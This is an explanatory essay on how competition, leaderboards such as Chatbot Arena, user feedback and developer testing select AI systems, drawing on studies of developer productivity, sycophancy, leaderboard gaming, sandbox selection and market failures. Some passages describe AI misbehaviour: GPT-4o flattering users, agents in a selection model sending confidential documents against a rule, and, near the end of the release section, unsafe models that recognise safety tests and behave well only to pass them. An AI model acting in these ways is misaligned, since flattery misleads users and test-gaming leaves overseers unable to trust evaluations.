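When a task allowed AI, developers were free to work without it, and using it slowed them down on average. They may have benefited in other ways, such as by expending less effort or enjoying the work more, which could be a good reason to accept slower work, but they were wrong about how AI affected their speed.

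That result applies to developers who knew their projects very well and used tools from early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, but METR believes they understate the time saved.

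The reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed to that. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would probably have saved the most time. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could not say by how much.

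Developers could also tell to some extent where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 6 per cent overall, but by 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

People now estimate much larger speedups. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but a smaller increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. The tools have changed since the 2025 trial, so it doesn't show that today's estimates are wrong, but it does show why feeling faster can't replace measuring speed.

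Even accurate timing of a developer's work can leave out extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and the number of incidents had all grown several times faster than their output. A developer who judges an assistant by their own output may never see the extra hours a reviewer spends.

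### The case for trusting users' choices

Economists call the preferences people show through their choices revealed preferences. Many defend them as the best available guide to what benefits people, because users know their own aims and outsiders do not. Someone who tells an assistant about a quarrel may want comfort rather than a verdict. If so, an expert who marks the comforting answer as sycophantic has misunderstood the request. One protester quoted by Lai compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

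Outsiders also misjudge how much AI helps users, sometimes by more than the users do. In METR's first trial, economics experts predicted that AI would save the developers 39 per cent of their time, and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent. Using either prediction instead of the developers' own estimates would have increased the error.

Users also helped expose the fault in GPT-4o. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company pulled it after users complained of sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

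This is good evidence that users can recognize sycophancy, but the A/B tests still missed it, because users there had approved of the model. That may be because each person in an A/B test sees only their own conversations, and praise for one's own idea can easily seem deserved. After the release, people could compare answers and notice that the model was praising everybody. They could also explain what was wrong, which they couldn't do through clicks or visits.

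The defence of revealed preference therefore works better for what users say on reflection than for how often they return. OpenAI has used the weaker version, based on return visits, even though users had also returned more often to HH. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the rollback, said that OpenAI cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. But it also said that the company tracked whether they returned, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

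### When experience corrects approval

After the rollback, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when a fault becomes obvious with use. For example, users may enjoy constant praise at first but tire of it within days, and a person who regrets sending a message that an assistant wrote may write the next one without its help.

Time helps much less when people can't see what would have happened otherwise. The developers in METR's first trial typically had tens or hundreds of hours of experience with AI models, and they still misjudged their speed after weeks of timed work. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so can't see how long it would have taken the other way. METR made that comparison by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and averaging over many of them.

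Measuring long-term satisfaction also helps less when harm is rare and honest advice often annoys users. Suppose a flattering assistant gives bad advice in one conversation in ten, and its user notices the harm in one case in five. After 50 conversations, the user has received bad advice five times and noticed once. A franker assistant gives no bad advice but says something unwelcome in three conversations in ten, or 15 of the 50. Unless the one failure the user noticed was serious, the user may well still prefer the flatterer, and long-term satisfaction scores will reflect that preference.

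Flattery can also change how people interpret the evidence against it. Suppose an assistant persuades a user that they were right in a quarrel with a friend. The user does not apologize, and the friend stops calling. The user may then conclude that the friend was unreasonable, as the assistant led them to believe. Cheng and colleagues did not follow their participants long enough to see whether this happens, but they found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and so gave users less reason to doubt their own.

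Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring sycophantic answers if they could recognize them as sycophantic. A developer could test this by showing some users how the same assistant would answer the other person in the quarrel. It could also give randomly chosen users a franker version for a month, and later ask them whether they had made up with the friend they had quarrelled with. Their answers would be better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up or a vote between two replies they had just read.

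## Leaderboards and developers' decisions about what to release

Users can choose only among the systems that developers release. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer usually ends up with several versions of a new model, each better than the others at some tasks, and has to pick one as the official release. OpenAI made such a choice before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o.

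Suppose a developer has two candidate models. One asks a question when a request is unclear, and the other guesses. The one that guesses scores slightly higher on the company's tests, so the company releases it, and it gains 50 million users. Those users may well have preferred it to the other products on sale, but nobody knows whether they would have liked the unreleased one more. If every developer uses the same test to choose what to release, users can't correct the test's mistakes by switching products.

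### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known test of this kind, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to the website types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. The project later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

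Hiding the models' names removes much of what makes market share hard to interpret. Visitors who don't know which model is which can't vote for one because its brand is familiar, its app came preinstalled, or it is popular.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate players of games and sports. Each AI model has a strength, π, and the formula gives its chance of winning:

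Probability that A beats B = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B))

If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 67 per cent of the time. The formula also predicts that A would beat C 75 per cent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. A lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning. This method is fairer than counting victories because it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

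The ratings reflect what visitors like. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used Arena votes to estimate these preferences. Voters tended to prefer models that did well on independent tests, but they also liked a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers. Caoui estimated that the value users got from the available models rose by 38 to 54 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models accounted for 71 per cent of the gain in coding, while tone, readability and formatting accounted for nearly half of the gain in practical advice.

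A high rating is therefore better evidence that a model can write code than that it gives good advice. The dislike of tentative answers is a particular problem because a model that doesn't know the answer should be tentative.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues examined Arena's records from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had been testing many unreleased models at once under invented names. Meta had 27 of these private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google had 10. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

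Even if all 27 variants were equally good, one would come top by luck. A rating based on a limited number of votes will be somewhat too high or too low, and the standard deviation measures how large these errors typically are. If the errors follow a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of being rated more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47 per cent. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings is 2.0 standard deviations above the variants' true level.

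After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of a rating is about 11 points. The luckiest of 27 equal variants would therefore look about 22 points better than it is. Four times as many votes would halve this error.

In practice, some variants are better than others. If their true levels also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the best score will be about 31 points above the average. Choosing the highest scorer then improves the released model, but by only about half as much as the scores suggest.

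Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organizers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The model that wins the votes may also differ from the one people can use. The model Meta entered reached second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable model and said it would tighten its rules.

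### Who gets the votes and the data

Arena showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3 per cent. Each battle also gives the developers a sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

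These data are useful because the requests are partly predictable. For instance, 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. Another AI model compared the copies' answers to these requests with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also gave the copies MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

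| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's share of wins on the kind of request Arena users make, but didn't improve its general knowledge. People who ask similar things might still find the model more useful. But many Arena users are software developers, whose interests not everyone shares. For example, one sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

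Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcement, far more than the 47 it listed as retired. This can distort the ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the conditions of the contest stay the same. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 per cent. A model that was good at other languages but was removed before this rise would have a rating based mostly on English. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two tasks, retiring one of them halfway through changed the ranking of the other three.

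### The organizers' reply and the new rules

In its reply, Arena disputed several of these findings. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, including some that work with images. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the training experiment did not measure success with human voters.

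The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 variants and collects 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new visitors voted. The calculation used above for 27 variants gives a similar figure, about 14 points. Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the scores varied.

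Arena seems to be right that luck adds few points and that new votes remove them. The same margin of error explains why the two identical copies scored differently, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one system is better.

But fresh votes can't correct for a variant that suits Arena's visitors better than it suits other people, or that wins votes by sounding confident. The organizers did not regard this as a fault. They said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Their view is reasonable if "better" means more satisfying to voters, but a variant that wins by sounding confident is no improvement for someone who cares about accuracy.

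Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often in July 2025. That September, it began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until they had received enough votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a model with an early public score must be identical to the one its developer later releases. But developers can still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three.

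Arena now also measures how models behave during longer tasks, and has had to repair some of these measures. One of them, steerability, originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every conversation turn it could judge.

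Developers are also among Arena's customers. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena has sold them detailed evaluations since September 2025, and that its annualized revenue was $100 million by June 2026. Arena therefore has a reason to please the companies it ranks, but also to keep its rankings credible, because few companies would pay for evaluations that nobody trusted.

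### Rewarding the value of an answer

Arena gives a model the same credit for an answer slightly better than its opponent's as for one far better. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this can encourage developers to build models that are fairly good at everything when users would benefit more from specialized models.

In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, an existing model is worth 5 points to users on each of two tasks, say coding and translation. A developer building a new model has 12 points of ability to divide between the tasks. Users choose separately for each task and usually, but not always, pick the better model. They propose replacing the win rate with a weighted win rate, the chance that users pick a model multiplied by the value of its answer.

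| New model | Average win rate | Average weighted win rate | Total value users get from both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for coding, 6 for translation | 73% | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 12 for coding, 0 for translation | 50% | 6.0 | 17.0 |

A developer who wants to win as often as possible will build the all-rounder. But the specialist is better for users, because they get much better code and can keep using the old model for translation. The weighted win rate rewards the developer for building the specialist.

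The ordinary win rate sometimes favours specialists. If the developer had only 8 points to divide, a specialist would win more often, because an all-rounder would be worse than the existing model at both tasks. But Donahue and Raghavan prove that when a new model has enough ability for the ordinary win rate to favour spreading it evenly, the weighted win rate leads to a better result for users.

They also show that a model can improve and gain users while leaving people worse off on average. Suppose one model's answers are worth 5 points and another's are worth 1. Hardly anyone picks the worse model by mistake. If its answers improve to 4 points, 27 per cent of users pick it, and the average value across all users falls from about 4.9 points to 4.7.

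To use the weighted win rate, a leaderboard would have to measure how valuable each answer is. Donahue and Raghavan suggest asking voters for a rating, such as one to five stars. Ratings would separate good answers from barely adequate ones, but flattery could raise an answer's rating as easily as it increases its votes.

### Testing models in a simulated market

Arena's visitors compare two answers and then move on. In a real market, people remember which assistant helped them last time, and a new model has to persuade them to switch from one they already use. Kim, Salemi and colleagues propose testing models in simulated markets that include this history (*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, 2026).

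A small demonstration used seven models, 500 factual questions and ten simulated users, who began without a favourite model. For each question, a user picked a model, usually one that had done well before, and then adjusted their preference for it according to whether the answer was correct. Six models competed in the first half, and the seventh joined for the second half.

Qwen3 scored highest on the questions alone, with 60 compared with 43 for its nearest rival, Kimi K2.5. It handled 58 per cent of requests in the second half when it was in the market from the start, but only 36 per cent when it entered late against the same six rivals. DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker model, handled about 12 per cent either way.

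Qwen3 came first in both cases, but its share depended heavily on when it arrived. There were only ten users, so chance may have affected the exact figures.

Kim and colleagues compare these shares with a "fair share" proportional to each model's test score. By this standard, Qwen3 should have had 29 per cent, and both its actual shares were too large. But it isn't clear why market shares should be proportional to test scores. If everyone knew that Qwen3 was the most accurate model and cared only about accuracy, they would all use it and get more correct answers. A large share is a problem only if people would be better off with another model.

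Users in this simulation also learn immediately whether each answer is correct, as people more often do with code than with medical advice. Such simulations would be more useful for judging merit if some users discovered mistakes late or never.

### Success in a sandbox

Developers also select AI systems during training, often in a sandbox, a closed test environment where a program scores the results. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when systems that did well in a sandbox interact with people who also care how the systems behave.

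Their model follows a lineage, a population of copies of one AI agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took that action leaves the same number of new copies, and the others leave none.

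Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy always completes the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which takes five generations on average.

Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies complete the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, matching how often the environment rewards each. A randomly chosen copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens to a lineage of 100 copies over ten generations if each successful copy leaves two new ones and the environment rewards the task eight times.

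| Copies that complete the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Size of lineage after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 90% | 74% | 441 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The 80 per cent lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each of the eight task generations and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each of the other two. The copies most likely to succeed individually belong to a different lineage, which dies out. Ranking the agents by how often each copy succeeds therefore gives a different order from ranking them by which lineage spreads.

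In a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks, the ranking changes. If the lineage that always completes the task starts out the same size as the one that completes it 80 per cent of the time, it will make up 90 per cent of their combined population after ten generations. As in Eicher's simulation, selection can't favour a quality that the test doesn't measure. Here it removes good conduct, because copies that obey the rule leave no successors. A developer who looked only at sandbox results would choose the lineage that is certain to fail once conduct matters.

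Giving the agent a second goal doesn't necessarily solve this. If the agent weighs the task against the rule using fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even when people never reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent can instead learn from experience how often people reward each action. But later training in a sandbox can undo what it learned.

The advantage of a mixture depends on all the copies facing the same outcome. If each copy met its own user and users differed independently, some copies would always succeed, and the lineage would grow fastest by always completing the task. Real AI products face both individual and shared outcomes. One customer may cancel a subscription over an assistant's behaviour, but a scandal can lead a company to withdraw an AI model from everyone. A company can also repair a faulty AI model, whereas in the mathematical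 model a single wrong choice leaves a copy with no successors.

Even the fastest-growing mixture isn't necessarily good, because it matches what people reward, and Brennan and colleagues point out that people may reward the wrong things. If users reward an assistant for sending confidential documents, selection will favour the copies that send them.

### Holding a model back

Sometimes a developer's tests lead it to delay a model or keep it private. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it slowed the release and expanded its safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI paused some work days after its rival Anthropic insisted it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing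 to sell shares to the public, so falling behind could have been expensive.

OpenAI released the model in September after all. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it went first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying customers, while only a small group of trusted testers got access to its most powerful hacking abilities. Ordinary users could therefore judge only part of what the model could do.

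In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking abilities, although internal documents described it as the company's most capable model so far, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access so that they could strengthen their defences first. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company had no plans to release another model that appeared to be stronger still.

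Anthropic may have reasons besides safety for keeping Model 2 private. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the model might be specialized for work inside the company, or that Anthropic might worry that releasing it would help others advance faster. A model without customers can still be more capable than every model on the market, and it may even influence later models if its developer uses it for research.

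Developers' safety policies can also depend on what their rivals do. In February 2026 Anthropic ended its policy of pausing development when a model might be dangerous, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026) says the new policy allows the company to release the kinds of models competitors have already deployed. OpenAI had added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

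The argument for such clauses is that holding back protects people less once the same dangerous abilities are available elsewhere. The cautious company also loses customers to the careless one. But a second dangerous system can add to the danger. Suppose that, without competitive pressure, three developers would accept a 1, 2 and 5 per cent chance that their model causes a disaster. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 8 per cent. If the two more cautious developers relax their standards to match the third, it rises to about 14 per cent, even though no model is riskier than the one already on the market.

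Clauses like these permit a release but don't require one. Anthropic withheld both Mythos Preview and Model 2 after changing its policy. But the clauses make it harder to tell whether a released model met the developer's original standard or the developer lowered that standard in response to a rival's release.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose that a safe model passes a safety test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time. If we thought before the test that a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a pass raises the probability of safety from 50 to 83 per cent. Now suppose that half of unsafe models recognize the test and behave well enough to pass as often as safe ones do. Unsafe models then pass 57.5 per cent of the time, and a pass raises the probability of safety only to 62 per cent.

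A failed test is still informative, because safe models fail only 5 per cent of tests, while unsafe ones fail 42.5 per cent. A developer that withholds a model after a failed test therefore has better evidence for its decision than one that releases a model after a pass.

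## Faults buyers cannot see and harms that fall on others

Buyers usually know even less about an AI system than the developer that tested it. A school buying a marking program wants it to mark correctly, but may have no way to check whether it does before signing the contract. When buyers can't observe a quality they care about, a system that has it gains no advantage over one that only appears to have it.

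Competition can also reward bad systems even when buyers know exactly what they are getting. A company may buy a program that makes a million unwanted sales calls because it knows the calls bring in money. The annoyance to the people who answer is an externality, a harm that falls on people who did not choose the system. More information about the program would not change the company's choice, because the company doesn't suffer that harm.

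### A better deal for the buyer and a worse one overall

A hypothetical letting agency can choose between two programs that screen applicants for flats. One of them, Quick, needs less checking by staff than the other, but it rejects more of the suitable applicants, who each lose €600 on average because they have to keep searching.

| Per application | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's saving | €40 | €30 |
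| Chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable tenant | 5% | 1% |
| Average loss to applicants | €30 | €6 |
| Total benefit | €10 | €24 |

Quick will spread among agencies that consider only their own savings, even if its seller publishes the error rates. An agency that switches from Careful to Quick gains €10 per application and costs applicants €24. An agency that cared about applicants would choose Careful if it knew the error rates, but might choose Quick if the seller hid them.

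### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. His best-known example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price.

The same could happen with AI assistants. Suppose a good assistant is worth €100 a month to a buyer and costs €70 to provide, while a lemon is worth €20 and costs €10. If a quarter of the assistants on sale are lemons, buyers will pay up to 0.75 × €100 + 0.25 × €20 = €80, and sellers of good assistants can make a profit. If half are lemons, buyers will pay only €60, so sellers of good assistants leave. Buyers then realize that only lemons remain, and the price falls to €20 or less. With these numbers, good assistants disappear once lemons make up more than 37.5 per cent of the market.

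Competition then favors worse assistants, although every buyer would rather pay €80 for a good assistant than €20 for a lemon. But the market collapses only if buyers can't learn from experience or from one another. If subscribers can recognize a lemon after a month, they will cancel, and sellers of good assistants can attract them with a free trial.

### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

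Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested how people respond to lemons in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. The good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and the lemons 15 per cent. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 per cent of the time on their own, based on earlier studies.

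Different groups faced three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Half of the groups saw only the systems' names, and the others also saw an accuracy score. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, so these groups could rule out any system with a low score but couldn't be sure that one with a high score was good. One more group, with nine lemons, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify the one good system with certainty.

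The table shows how often delegated decisions should have been right, given these settings, and how often participants delegated. The last column combines participants who saw accuracy scores with those who didn't.

| Lemons among ten systems | Correct if people chose a system at random | Correct if people avoided low scores | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
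| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

With three lemons, the average person would have done best to delegate every decision, even without seeing any scores, but participants made 40 per cent of the decisions themselves. With nine lemons, they should have delegated nothing, but they delegated a third. They learned after every decision whether it had been correct, yet they kept overestimating the number of lemons when there were few and underestimating it when there were many.

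The accuracy scores didn't clearly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more of every ten decisions right than people who saw only names. With six lemons they got 0.8 more right, and with nine the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants with full information got about three more of every ten decisions right than those who saw only names. They delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, distrusted AI or wanted to stay in control.

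When people saw only names, lemons received about the same share of delegated decisions as they would have under random choice, so a system's popularity was no evidence of its quality. The scores made popularity more informative, but lemons with high scores still benefited from them.

The experiment did not test whether lemons drive out good sellers, because there were no real sellers and the price never changed. The researchers also replaced the ten systems after every decision, so no system could earn a reputation. Few real products are wrong 85 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. It would be much harder to tell which of two systems was worse if one were right 80 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent.

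### Sepsis alerts in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that used patients' records to predict who would develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, which encouraged hospitals to adopt such tools. But hospitals commonly start using these tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

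Several outside teams, including one led by Wong in 2021, later tested the Epic model and found that it often performed poorly. Researchers usually report such a model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the Epic model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

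One possible reason is that the model treated a patient's antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they may have learned nothing new from some of the model's correct predictions. A doctor who saw such an alert might still have counted it as a success.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set each version's alert level to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

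| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better in every health system, but most of its alerts were still false alarms, partly because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, about 18 of every 1,000 visits in the study involved sepsis. The model would catch 11 of these but also flag 4 per cent of the other 982 visits, or about 39. In Oregon the AUC was lower, but a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis because the condition was more than three times as common there. So a hospital can't predict how many false alarms it will get from the AUC alone, even if the seller reports it honestly. Wong and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether its alerts saved lives.

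By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first. The number still using the first version is poor evidence of its quality, since the same company had offered a better version for three years.

Hospitals could have found the model's faults, since they had the records they needed to test it. But testing takes time and money, and one hospital's published results help all the others, so each hospital has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

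### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

The Epic model was often poor at the task it was sold for. Another health program may have been good at predicting what its developers trained it to predict, but that was not what patients needed. The program chose people for extra help with complex health problems and guided care for more than 70 million people in the United States, according to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*.

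The program used the cost of a patient's health care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors reported in 2019 that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

Two equally ill patients might each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it, while the other has trouble getting appointments and receives only $7,000 worth. If the program offers extra help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, it will choose only the patient who already gets enough care. Predicting costs more accurately would not solve this. If health organizations chose among competing programs by how well they predicted costs, they would favor programs with this fault.

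Obermeyer's team estimated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, a figure also cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the team later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The original findings came from one academic medical centre, so the bias may have been larger or smaller elsewhere.

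In this case, a hidden fault also harmed people other than the buyers. Some of the organizations that bought the program probably wanted to treat patients fairly, but they couldn't detect the bias by checking its predictions against costs. The patients it passed over had not chosen the program and were unlikely to notice that they hadn't been offered help.

### Fair systems in an unfair market

Even if every buyer checks its own system for bias, the market as a whole can be unfair. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) proves this for lenders that use software to decide who gets a loan. It calls a lender's software fair if people who would repay are equally likely to get an offer whatever group they belong to.

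In the main example, two lenders each have plenty of data on a majority group and build their own software to assess its members. Neither has enough data on a minority group, so both buy the same program from an outside company. Suppose each program wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the people who would repay. Each lender is then fair, because it rejects them equally often in both groups.

But people can apply to both lenders. If the lenders' mistakes about the majority are unrelated, both reject only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of good borrowers in that group. For the minority, the second lender repeats the first one's mistakes, so 20 per cent of good borrowers get no loan. The gap between the groups is 16 percentage points. If β is each lender's rate of wrong rejections, the gap in this example is β(1 − β).

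The harm depends on how many lenders use the outside program. If only one lender used it and the other used equally accurate software that made different mistakes, the gap would disappear. A system can therefore become worse for the people it affects because more buyers choose it, even though the system hasn't changed.

A gap can also arise if both lenders serve the whole majority but only some of the minority can apply to both. Similarly, *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) discusses students who apply to several colleges and need only one to accept them. Even if each college decides fairly, students from different groups may not be equally likely to get a place somewhere.

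Correcting one lender's software can make the market less fair. Suppose a small lender serves only minority borrowers and never makes a mistake. A large lender serves everyone, but wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good minority borrowers and no good majority borrowers. All good borrowers can still get a loan, because the small lender accepts those the large one rejects. If a regulator then requires the large lender to treat the groups equally, and the lender complies by rejecting 20 per cent of good borrowers in both, some good majority borrowers will be unable to get a loan because the small lender doesn't serve them.

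Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often such corrections backfire, using data on about 890,000 loans from the website Lending Club. The data did not record race or sex, so they compared people with and without mortgages. In three experiments, two lenders competed for the same borrowers. When the software had learned from only 300 loans, correcting it widened the gap across the market in more than three quarters of runs. When it had learned from 100,000 loans, this happened in 16 to 30 per cent of runs. But the changes can be small. In one run, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

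### When a better system doesn't pay

A buyer's choice can also depend on which systems other buyers use. In *The Surprising Persistence of Bad Signals* (2017), Butler imagines five vending machines that sell sweets in a place where many coins are fake. All five check a coin's size, which catches half the fakes. Another kind of detector checks how well the coin conducts electricity and catches 80 per cent. If a machine rejects a coin, the customer tries it in the others.

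For every 100 fakes, each machine accepts 10. If one owner installs the better detector, that machine accepts 4 of the 20 fakes that come to it first. But the other machines reject 40 fakes for their size, and all 40 end up at the machine with the new detector, which accepts 8 of them. The owner now loses 12 sweets instead of 10. If all five owners switched, each would lose only 4, but nobody gains by switching first.

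The owners know exactly how good both detectors are, yet the worse one keeps the whole market. A bank choosing software to detect fraud could face the same problem if its rivals all use another program. When lenders use different programs, an honest borrower whom one lender wrongly rejected gets a second chance, but so does a fraudster, so whether variety is good depends on who benefits from it.

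### Putting a price on harm

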